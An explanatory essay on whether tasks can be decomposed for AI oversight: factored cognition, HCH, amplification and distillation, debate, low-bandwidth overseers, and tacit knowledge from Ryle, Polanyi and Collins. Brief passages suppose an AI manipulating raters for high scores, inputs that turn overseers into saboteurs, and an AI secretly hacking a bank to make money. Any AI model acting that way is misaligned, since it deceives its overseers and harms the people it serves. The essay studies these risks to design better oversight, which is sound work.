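# Tasks that resist decomposition: intuition, tacit knowledge and holistic judgment

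## What does it mean for a task to resist decomposition?

Decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller problems, solving those separately and combining the results. Long multiplication works this way, as does a company audit in which one accountant checks the payroll and another counts the stock. People seem to do other tasks less well when they divide them. Ten readers who each see thirty pages of a detective novel will struggle to say whether the solution fits the clues, and a doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can point to the sign she noticed.

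The difference matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. AI systems may eventually do work that no single person can judge, and several proposals for supervising such work depend on splitting it into pieces that a person with little background can do or check. Engineers already split tasks for language models in simpler ways. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that use extra computation while a model is answering, describes a software project that its designers divide by hand into design, coding, code completion, code review and testing. With a fixed list like this, the model doesn't have to plan, but the list can't adapt to an unusual input. The supervision proposals, however, need a way to split questions for which nobody has a standard procedure.

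### Factored cognition and the decomposition tree

Developers know how to train a machine learning system when they have a clear metric or can easily give feedback on its outputs. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research non-profit Ought, points out that open-ended questions such as "Should I get this medical procedure?" offer neither. Ought responded by studying *factored cognition*, solving a hard problem by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks and giving each worker only limited context.

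Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a talk from May 2018, describes a system in which each person receives one question and a short time to work on it, for example fifteen minutes. The person can write notes, reply, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different person, who sees none of the surrounding work and can ask subquestions in turn. The questions and answers form a *decomposition tree*. Each worker's task is a *node*, and the cap on how much the worker may read or how long they may work is the node's *context limit*. Workers can also pass each other pointers, which are references to a long document or list, so a person can ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car without copying the novel into the question.

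Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sketched such a tree for the question of which of two public transit designs is better. A shortened version looks like this:

- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which design is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of passengers does each design serve well or badly?
    - How much capacity will each design have, and how many people will use it?
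    - How common will delays and breakdowns be?
  - Which design costs less in total?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - What will maintenance cost over time?
    - How should the city weigh immediate costs against distant ones?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

The worker who looks up the building costs of comparable projects doesn't need to know anything about passengers or delays. Her answer goes to the worker comparing total costs, whose answer goes to the person with the original question, who reads three short answers and decides. The decision still involves value judgments, such as how much risk the city should accept. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a system trained on trees like this one would learn those judgments along with the factual skills.

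### Why oversight researchers want small pieces

A supervisor can check an AI system's final results or the steps that lead to them. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a page from the organisation's later online primer, places these two approaches at opposite ends of a spectrum. Developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole and grade its results. A process-based system follows a breakdown of the task that people can understand, and people supervise the individual steps.

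Grading results works well for a game of Go, where the rules determine who won, but badly for the transit question, because evidence about how a transit system turned out takes about ten years to arrive. Supervisors could reward a quicker measure, such as how satisfied passengers say they are, but Christiano and colleagues warned that an AI system trained hard on such a measure may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

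With a tree, a bad answer could only come from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. Ought considered this a much better starting point, though "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour. Isolating the workers also helps, because someone who spends fifteen minutes on one question cannot spend weeks building a private understanding that never reaches the written record.

Some researchers want even smaller pieces. A *low-bandwidth overseer* is a worker restricted to inputs so small that someone could in principle list and check every possible one. This is partly for security, since a short input leaves little room for an argument that would mislead or corrupt the worker. But the worker also loses most of what a person normally brings to a full page of text.

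### HCH, amplification and distillation

*HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised case in which the tree of subquestions can grow without limit. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers any subquestion exactly as she would if she had the same machine to consult. The definition refers to itself, so expanding it gives an endless tree of copies of one person. Nobody can build this, but researchers use it to think about what a person's judgment might amount to if delegation took no time or effort.

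The work required by a real tree grows very quickly with depth. If every node asks ten subquestions, the tenth level below the root holds ten billion nodes, and at fifteen minutes each they need about 285,000 years of work. Paul Christiano's proposal avoids this by adding one level at a time and training a model after each addition. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses *H* for a human, *M* for a model, and Amp(*M*) for the procedure in which *H* answers a question with access to *M*. Developers repeatedly train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*). The move from *M* to Amp(*M*) is called *amplification*, and it makes a weak agent more capable because many copies of it can share the work. Training a fast model to reproduce the answers of the slower system is called *distillation*.

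In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, *H* reads a question, asks the model a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then writes a final answer. Early in training the model replies at random, so *H* can answer only what she could have answered alone. Once the model has learned to copy those easy answers, *H* can handle slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones, and the model learns the harder answers next. The teamwork need not be efficient, because the model still has something to learn from if ten copies together do 10% better than one.

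*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a slow search through possible continuations improves on the suggestions, and the network then learns to predict what the search would choose. Christiano's scheme replaces the search with a human who delegates, so it needs an assumption that Go does not. The summary explicitly assumes that some people, given unlimited time and memory and assistants as intelligent as themselves, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. This assumption is very strong, and it fails if important problems cannot be broken into parts.

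The available test of the training loop was a modest one. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems. In one of them a permutation σ rearranges up to 64 items, and the question is where item *x* ends up after many applications of σ. The split here is exact:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))$$

A question about 2*k* applications thus becomes two questions about *k* applications. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. But the procedure was a hand-written algorithm used in place of a human, and the researchers acknowledged that their results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

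Training also discards the tree. The distilled model may reach its answers by a different route, such as treating the problem as a whole, so someone still has to verify that its answers match the tree's.

### Debate

Debate needs only one branch of the tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.

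The full case for either destination is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints about beaches, temperatures and seasons, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both players are strong, each will have attacked the weakest point in the other's case, so the path is evidence about the whole tree. This assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question in each setting. Debate also requires the dispute to eventually reach a statement that the judge can assess. On a task where no such statement exists, debate would fail, and so would a tree of workers.

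### Three senses of resistance

Saying that a task resists decomposition may mean that no arrangement of small, isolated tasks would produce the answer. It may also mean that such an arrangement exists but is too large, because the tree of subtasks needs more nodes than anyone could run or train a model to imitate. Or it may mean that the task can be split, but into steps that workers can carry out without being able to tell whether they serve the original question.

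Language gives an example of how much work decomposition can require. A fluent speaker can see at a glance whether two sentences contradict each other, but this doesn't help when none of the workers knows the language. Ought therefore considered breaking the task down much further, for instance by computing a sentence's meaning from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases. It expected this computation to be intractable and finding the right breakdown to be substantially harder than judging the sentences.

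Needing a lot of computation does not by itself make the proposal unworkable. The designers never intend to run most of the tree, because a distilled model is supposed to predict its output with little computation, and Ought accepted exponentially large computations as long as they were correct in meaning. The proposal therefore depends on distillation. A model that automates 90% of the actions in an exponentially large tree still leaves an exponentially large number for people to do, so it has to replace entire subtrees at once. Ought thought that some domains would almost certainly resist that. How much it matters that a split needs a lot of computation therefore depends on how well models can learn to skip the work, and this may change as models improve.

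Engineers sometimes use the word "decompose" in a narrower way. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) extracts the deterministic parts of a job, makes them correct by construction and leaves only the remainder to a model. Nine models, ranging from one with 494 million parameters to a frontier system, scored identically on the decomposed subtasks. On the one task that did not decompose, the score still depended on the strength of the model. That dependence is a useful sign that a task resists decomposition, although the evidence comes from a single task. The result also does not show whether a large tree of patient workers could have split the remainder that the engineers could not.

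### The clerks who run a program they do not understand

The claim that a task cannot be decomposed is rarely right because, as Ought noted, workers in a decomposition tree can carry out any algorithm. But this offers little reassurance to anyone who wants oversight.

A hall of clerks could run any computer program, given enough clerks, slips of paper and time. Each clerk would only need to follow a few rules on a card, such as "if the slip you receive shows a 1, write a 0 and pass it to the left", because a program is a long series of steps of this kind. The hall could run a chess engine or even a large language model, which turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and turns the result back into text. No clerk would need to know whether the steps were producing a chess move or an essay.

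If a program can do a task, there is a way to split that task into pieces as small as anyone likes. The exceptions mostly concern access to information, as when a worker would need longer than her time limit to draw out something that only one person knows. Ought concluded that when factored cognition cannot solve a problem, the workers could have run the right program but failed to come up with it by combining short tasks.

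But the hall of clerks defeats the whole purpose of splitting the task. One clerk can check that another followed her card, and thousands of such checks can establish that the hall ran its program without error, but not that the program is a good one. Suppose the language model in the hall writes a persuasive but false report on the two transit designs. Every clerk worked honestly and meant well, but none could object, because none knew there was a report. The supervisors must judge the report by its results, just as they would have without the clerks, and the clerks make the process much slower.

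For this reason, loss of meaning is usually the kind of resistance that matters for supervision. In later notes on its talk, Ought defined factored cognition as the question of whether complex cognitive tasks can be split into relatively small, "semantically meaningful" pieces. Whether a piece is meaningful depends on the worker and on the context limit. An economist can make sense of the trade-off between immediate and distant costs in fifteen minutes, but someone who has never heard of interest rates probably cannot. A longer limit would help the second worker, but it would also make her work harder to check. If one person works on the entire problem for a year, the task is no longer decomposed.

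A task can be hard to break into meaningful pieces for several reasons. It may require *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but has not stated and perhaps cannot state. A fact-checker may rely on such knowledge, but a node receives only what somebody has written down. A task may also require long learning. A newcomer with fifteen minutes lacks the concepts that a student halfway through a mathematics textbook has developed through many earlier exercises. In open-ended search, the useful subquestions may become clear only late in the work, or may never be put into words, as when someone gives up on a puzzle and suddenly sees the solution the next day. Recognising a face depends on a pattern that extends across the image, and a small patch of the photograph may contain almost none of it. Finally, some tasks depend on a *global property*, a property of the whole that nobody can determine from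 any small part, such as the consistency of a novel's plot.

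## Which tasks do critics say cannot be split, and what is the reply?

OpenAI said that amplification assumes that even if a person can't do or judge a whole task, she can identify clear smaller components of a piece she is given. For example, someone defending a computer network could consider attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, and then how the two might work together. Critics point to tasks that people do well without being able to name any components.

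### Translation

Wei Dai, who has debated Christiano's proposals at length, suggested translation as an example, and Christiano accepted in *Universality and security amplification* that it shows a real limit. A bilingual person has seen many phrases paired with their translations, and from these she has learned to translate phrases she has never met. But she may be able to use this knowledge only by reading a phrase and seeing what translation comes to mind. If so, she cannot divide the work of translating among other people.

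The French sentence *Elle lui a posé un lapin* means "She stood him up." A worker who sees only *lapin* will correctly translate it as "rabbit", and one who sees only *posé* will suggest "put down". Someone could write a rule for this idiom, but a fluent speaker relies on thousands of such associations and has never listed them.

Christiano proposed to "go on breaking tasks down anyway". He accepted that no translator would see the whole sentence and that the translation would be worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the system might know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary.

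### Why Christiano would split the sentence anyway

Christiano's reason is the security that short inputs offer. He calls any series of messages that turns a worker against the whole effort an *attack*. Adding workers doesn't help, because ten copies of one person who all read the same attack will all become saboteurs. Short inputs help only if every successful attack is too long to fit in them.

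To make this precise, Christiano imagined drawing questions at random, using the many strategies that a well-meaning person might use to think of one. If μ(*Q*) is the probability of drawing the question *Q*, then the complexity of *Q* is

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

so a question that hardly ever comes up counts as complex. Half of the time, the procedure picks a random question and then draws one of its subquestions. "When did this happen?" could arise while someone is asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu, and it gains probability from both. If each question has *N* subquestions, and *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to a subquestion *Q′*, then

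$$\mu(Q') \geq \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

With *N* = 16, the subquestion is simpler than the question it came from as long as that question contributes less than 1/32 of the sum, so the subquestion must omit about five bits of information about its origin. A worker should therefore be unable to guess the larger question from the small one. But a translator working on part of a sentence needs to know the rest of it.

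If every split makes questions simpler, repeated splitting eventually leads to questions that nobody can split further. Christiano hoped these would all be simpler than the simplest attack on a careful person. He expected someone to find a better definition of complexity than his.

Christiano then estimated how many questions a team could test. One person writing a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce two million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so the team's year of work would be worth 20 million to 2 billion random questions. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. He didn't know where between them the attacks would start, and both figures are intuitions that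 no search has tested.

### Two words or six pixels

With these numbers, a worker can see very little. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. In a greyscale image with sixteen shades, six pixels have about 17 million possible patterns, and 24 pixels have about 8 × 10²⁸. A low-bandwidth overseer therefore sees about two words or six pixels at a time at the safe end of Christiano's range, and less than a line of text even at the unsafe end.

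A *high-bandwidth overseer* is more like the workers in Ought's talk. She has between fifteen minutes and a day, and may read as much of the input as she can in that time. She can apply common sense to a request and notice when an answer looks strange, but someone could also slip a misleading argument into what she reads. One can easily imagine a tree of such people reasoning sensibly, because they would think much as people already do. However, Christiano's security argument applies to the other kind of overseer, so a defender of amplification cannot simply claim both advantages for the same overseer.

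If the low-bandwidth overseer can receive only 10⁸ possible inputs, someone could record her answer to each one in a lookup table and use the table in her place at every node. Anyone who doubts that a lookup table could plan a transit system, however many times the other nodes consult it, should equally doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

Christiano accepted this consequence. He thought that a small set of simple questions might form a "core" for reasoning, and that using the table of answers enough times could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. This claim is about general reasoning, not every skill. He acknowledged that the group would never solve some problems that individual people can, because it would lack their knowledge. He thought this might be acceptable if the group learned to use outside information well, including human experts. He put the chance at about 50%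 that amplification, if it works well, will use a core that people explicitly understand rather than a messier one learned from humans.

### Understanding a request

A system that has to look up its French may still be useful, but in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argued that splitting would also damage abilities the system cannot do without. To divide a request sensibly, a worker has to understand what the person meant, be trying to help, and know how. People may know much of this the way they know a language, so that they can use it only when they see the whole request and its context.

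Wei Dai described what he does when he tries to be helpful. He builds a picture of the other person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, uses it to interpret the request, and then looks for an action that respects the person's wishes and values while leaving them in control. He could not say exactly how he builds the picture or balances these considerations, so he could not write instructions for someone who sees two words at a time. Ambiguity makes the task harder, because a reader with a shallow grasp of a language often takes a sentence literally without noticing its second meaning, and so has no reason to ask for help.

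Suppose someone asks an AI system to make some money, and the system secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the person would object. Wei Dai considered mistakes like this hard to avoid if no worker can use her full understanding of people. Christiano replied that the system had been incompetent, which was a separate matter from whether it was *corrigible*, by which he meant that it cooperates with the person it serves and does not evade correction. Hacking the bank secretly to escape correction would violate this, but hacking it out of ignorance would not. He also thought that a competent system would easily avoid this mistake.

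Still, Christiano called the argument a reasonable but not decisive objection, and he agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities. He hoped to find a core that would start out poor at modelling people and improve with amplification, without ever working against the user. The disagreement remains unresolved because neither side could point to such a core or prove that none exists.

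Wei Dai also asked why anyone would need people for this. If the workers cannot use their native understanding, they become "human transistors", like clerks running a program they do not understand, and a programmer could write the same procedure for a computer. Christiano replied that the procedure might be correct but exponentially slow, in which case amplification and distillation could produce a fast approximation. He added that a person who answers small questions can still express much more than a programmer can write by hand.

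A split that looks harmless can still go wrong. Christiano imagined a tree that first asks "What does the user want?" and then asks what behaviour would be best given the answer. The first answer is only a guess about the user's values, but the second worker treats it as final, so she has no reason to learn more or to let the user correct her. He recommended telling the second worker that the values are a best guess and asking her what to do given that guess. Wei Dai and another participant in the discussion misread the example at first, even though they had the whole passage in front of them, which a low-bandwidth worker would not. Wei Dai suspected that more than 80% of readers would misread it too.

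### Ramanujan's continued fraction

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan seemed able to produce answers without working through them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu retells a famous story about him solving a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to *n*, and the house numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as those to its right. The task is to find *n* and *x*, given that *n* is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on, which solved the whole class of such problems. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

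Ordinary algebra can take the problem apart after the fact. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives

$$x^2 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

Multiplying both sides by 8 and adding 1 then gives

$$(2n+1)^2 - 2(2x)^2 = 1$$

This is a case of *Pell's equation*, *a*² − 2*b*² = 1, whose solutions come from the continued fraction for √2:

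$$\sqrt{2} = 1 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cdots}}$$

Cutting this off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and, a few steps later, 577/408. Setting 2*n* + 1 = 577 and 2*x* = 408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, the only answer in the required range.

A worker who knows school algebra could check any of these lines in a few minutes. But she would probably not think of multiplying by 8 and adding 1, because that step looks useful only to someone who recognises what it leads to. Zhu drew the same distinction between verifying a result and generating it. Mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's nearly 3,900 results, so explicit reasoning seems adequate for checking them. But Zhu saw no reason to think that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them, which he thought HCH needed to do to know everything that an AI system with similar abilities might know.

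Verification is enough for some purposes. If an AI system proposes a theorem and supplies a proof, a tree of people can check the proof without knowing how the system found it. But mathematics is unusually well suited to this. A doctor with a hunch about a patient, or an investor with a hunch about a company, can't offer anything comparable to a proof.

Ramanujan may also have been less mysterious than the story suggests. A reader's comment on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that an experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation in this puzzle within a minute, and would then think almost at once of continued fractions, a major theme of Ramanujan's own work. The comment also cites Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge. Berndt was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. According to Berndt,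 Ramanujan had even written down his famous remark, that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways, years earlier.

This makes it more plausible that the steps exist, but it does not show that workers can find them. A mathematician sees the connection quickly because she has spent hundreds or thousands of hours on similar problems, experience that a newcomer with fifteen minutes lacks.

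### Intuition as a missing explanation

*Intuition* usually means a judgment that someone reaches without access to the steps that produced it. Harth's essay *Intuition* considers a version of the Ramanujan argument by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who described such "magic flashes of intuition" as the hard cases for factored cognition. Harth objects that the usual definition covers far too much. People catch a ball without knowing how they worked out where it would land, and the answer to a simple multiplication appears in their heads, but they don't normally attribute either to intuition. Someone who feels certain that a conjecture is true and then finds a short proof will stop calling it an intuition and cite the proof, although the proof had nothing to do with the original feeling.

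Harth concludes that intuition is not a separate kind of thinking, and that people use the word when they cannot explain a result afterwards. He finds this more worrying than reassuring for factored cognition, because if hidden steps lie behind nearly all thinking, every worker in the tree depends on them. Somebody must still combine the answers to the subquestions, and the judge of a debate must still assess its final statement.

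Harth calls the computations that a person can run without being aware of their steps *primitives*. Most people have one for catching a ball, and a chess professional has many that turn a position on the board into a sense of how promising it is. A tree must either manage with the primitives its workers already have or help them develop new ones. But people usually develop primitives through talent and long experience, perhaps thousands of hours. Developers could start with an expert as the worker to give the tree a better stock of primitives, but he thinks the tree could not add many more.

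On this view, a task that experts solve by intuition can still be split if other people can reach the same answer by a longer route, using simpler primitives. The house puzzle is one example, but it doesn't establish how often this happens, and the longer route came from very experienced mathematicians.

### Dividing work between people

Critics of factored cognition think companies are bad at dividing hard problems among people, which they do every day. For example, a business owner may know what she wants from a contract while her lawyer knows the law. The critics expect the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who was also a lawyer would write alone, even though people have had centuries and a financial incentive to solve this problem. Some work, such as factory work, splits very well. But supervisors who want to split an entire research project must be able to split every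 part of it, and one part they cannot divide properly might ruin the result.

An engineer who had worked on many design teams described why his colleagues constantly had to explain things to each other. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change an algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem disappeared when someone realised that the customer needed something slightly different. Each member of a ten-person team therefore had to understand much of what the others were doing. He expected the project to collapse if a hundred people replaced the ten and each spent a tenth of the time on it.

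Ought ran a related experiment with mathematical programming puzzles. One person worked on a puzzle for a few minutes, then left notes in a shared document for the next person to continue from. A participant recalled spending each turn just trying to catch up. People kept repeating earlier work, and eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. Ought reportedly described similar results in its own write-up.

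One researcher had predicted much of this, including that someone would ignore the notes. He thought ten minutes was too short because explaining a problem to someone else is so difficult, and he would have been more optimistic about thirty. The participants also worked in a chain, where each person inherited the whole problem, rather than in a tree, where they could have delegated separate questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of handing over unfinished work than about decomposition in general.

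Defenders of HCH reply that it differs from a company in important ways. Economists often attribute firms' inefficiency to people's differing interests. For example, an employee may exaggerate her contribution so that her manager cannot tell whose work was useful. Copies of one person who want to help each other have less reason to do this. HCH also assumes unlimited free labour, so the copies can spend as long as they like on explanations.

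Shared goals don't make information easy to communicate, though. During the pandemic, one household spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. Its members then agreed to pay the house a dollar for each *microcovid*, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and trusted everyone to report honestly. This greatly reduced the negotiation because each person could see what an activity would cost the others. Good intentions also don't stop bad arguments from spreading. If someone deep in the tree returns an alarming but false message, the people above may pass it on because it sounds important, and the most persuasive messages will reach the top whether or not they are true.

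A better argument for AI systems is that designers can reuse a method of cooperation. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, but developers who use the same model at every node only have to work out a good procedure once. A prominent critic of the approach accepted this difference but wanted researchers to test such procedures on people before relying on them.

### Knowledge that nobody asks for

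The same need for shared understanding may exist inside a single mind. On one account, a person's understanding consists of a vast number of small routines, each inactive until it detects something relevant. A programmer may work from the rule that Python code runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac. The rule has exceptions, but she can use it safely without checking each routine first, because the relevant ones alert her when she writes a file path, designs a window or calls a system library.

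A worker in a decomposition tree answers her question and then leaves, so she misses any later discussion. If her colleagues consider an idea that she has already tried without success, she is not there to warn them. They could send her another question, but they would first have to suspect that she knew something useful.

The tree could compensate by checking each new plan against a list of possible problems. For the Python program, one worker could look for file paths and another for system calls, and each could report any conflict. This would catch the problems somebody had thought to list. An experienced programmer also knows many that she would not have listed, because she remembers them only when she sees the code that triggers them.

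## Can expertise be put into words?

If an expert could write down everything she knows, supervisors could give each worker in a decomposition tree the relevant part, and a longer checklist could replace the programmer who remembers a problem only when she sees the code. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether skill can be written down, and sociologists have watched scientists try to pass it on.

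### Instructions for following instructions

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is true from knowing *how* to do something, and he denied that skills consist of known truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions of his main argument, a regress. Suppose that acting intelligently always meant first considering a rule about how to act. A person can do this badly, for example by choosing a rule that doesn't fit the situation. To do it intelligently, she would first have to consider another rule about choosing rules, and before that another, so she would never act.

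Instruction manuals have the same problem. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) points out that someone following a manual needs to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. The manufacturer could add instructions for using a screwdriver, but the reader would have to know how to apply those too. Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a student understands the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More premises won't help him, because he lacks the ability to draw the conclusion.

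If Ryle is right, every worker in a tree uses skills that her instructions leave out. This alone is only a small problem for factored cognition, because the workers can already read and reason. The regress shows that some know-how must remain unwritten, but it doesn't show that any particular skill, such as diagnosing pneumonia, must.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, rejected Ryle's distinction and argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Roughly, a person knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. They answered Ryle's regress argument by denying that people must deliberately consider a fact to use it. A driver who brakes at a red light can use her knowledge that the light is red without stopping to think about it.

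An obvious objection to this view is that a learner can know a true fact about how to swim and still be unable to swim. She learns such a fact when an instructor points to someone in the pool and says, "That is a way you could swim too." Defenders reply that she doesn't know the fact under a *practical mode of presentation*, the way a swimmer knows it. Many critics find this notion obscure or circular, and Noë (2005) argued in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously.

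The philosopher Carlotta Pavese tried to clarify the notion of a practical representation by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can execute. On her account, people represent a task practically if they represent it through instructions they can carry out. This is much like decomposition and has the same limitation, because the instructions work only for someone who already has the abilities they call for.

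This dispute therefore matters less to a supervisor than one might expect. Even if an expert's skill consists entirely of knowing facts, one of those facts may be "*this* is how you do it", which she can demonstrate but not write down.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, claimed that people know more than they can tell. He explained this in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) by describing how attention works. Someone using a stick to feel her way in the dark at first notices it jerking against her palm. With practice, she stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip touching things. She still relies on the jerks, but she attends *from* them *to* the object at the other end. In the same way, people attend from the features of a face to the whole face, so they can recognise a friend among thousands without being able to say which features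 they used.

Polanyi thought that focusing on the parts of a whole could destroy their meaning. A word becomes noise when someone repeats it and listens to the sound, and a pianist who concentrates on her fingers can paralyse herself. This suggests that an expert may be unable to list the parts of a judgment while she is making it. But a camera could record the pianist's fingers without disturbing her, because her difficulty comes from watching them herself.

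Polanyi's other examples also leave room for an outside observer. A cyclist who is falling to one side at an angle α has to steer into a curve on that side. If her speed is *v*, the radius *r* of the curve should follow the rule

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

Most cyclists have never heard of this rule. It has been put into words, but the problem is that learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

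Polanyi saw striking confirmation of tacit knowledge in an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when asked. The experimenters could identify them because they had chosen them, so what a person cannot tell may still be easy for someone else to find out.

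Polanyi made a stronger claim about the classes in which students learn to identify diseases, rocks and plants. He wrote that the knowledge they gain "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures". Unlike the regress, this claim can be tested by experiment.

### Building a laser from the literature

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. It was small enough for an ordinary laboratory, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how other scientists learned to make one in *The TEA Set* (1974). He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique.

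Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Scientists told him of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser himself, and both failed.

Some of the missing information was simple. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and suggested that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow these equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

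Someone could easily have written down that the electrodes don't have to be exact. Nobody had passed this on, partly because the laboratories were competing. One scientist said that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth, and another said that published articles never contained enough for anyone else to build the device. Collins acknowledged that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find unstated knowledge. His study shows that the existing literature was inadequate, but a fuller literature might have done better. One later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

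### Grease and patience

Secrecy played a smaller part in Collins's later study, because both sides wanted the technique to spread. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported a *quality factor* of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, which means that a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy very slowly. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with this property, but Western laboratories could not reproduce the measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a group at Glasgow University that succeeded in June 1999, after spending a week in Moscow and receiving two visits from a Russian colleague.

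The experimenters measure the quality factor by hanging a crystal in a loop of thread, making it vibrate in a vacuum and recording how quickly the vibration fades. Friction in the thread or its clamp makes the result too low. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, but the Russian visitor used fine Chinese silk and made the loop as short as possible. He sometimes greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and found that some people's skin was too dry, so they began recording "Fred-grease" and "George-grease" in the laboratory notebook.

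Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow group mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important, and its diagram showed a very short thread. But readers could easily take the diagram as schematic, and nobody had a way to specify the right amount of grease. One Glasgow physicist judged it from the band of grease the thread left on the crystal.

The leader of the Glasgow group thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. They used to accept a number after a morning of similar results, but their visitor would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed one. Working beside him also convinced them that the Moscow results were genuine, so they persisted through months of failure. Collins thought authors could report some of this in their papers, for example that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample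 now takes about seven.

A community might lose a skill that people can learn only through personal contact. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that this could happen to nuclear weapons design. If design work stopped and no new generation learned it, anyone who later wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it rather than copy it. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

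To test how much outsiders could work out for themselves, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts that they succeeded. This shows that people can sometimes rediscover knowledge they cannot get from an expert. It doesn't contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi, because the three had to work the design out afresh and never had to build it.

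### Where to look on a chick

Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after they hatch, because feeding them wastes money. Professional sexers examine a pinhead-sized bump, called the *bead*, inside the chick's vent. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers claim in many cases to have no idea how they decide. This looks like the kind of trained recognition that Polanyi thought nobody could put into words.

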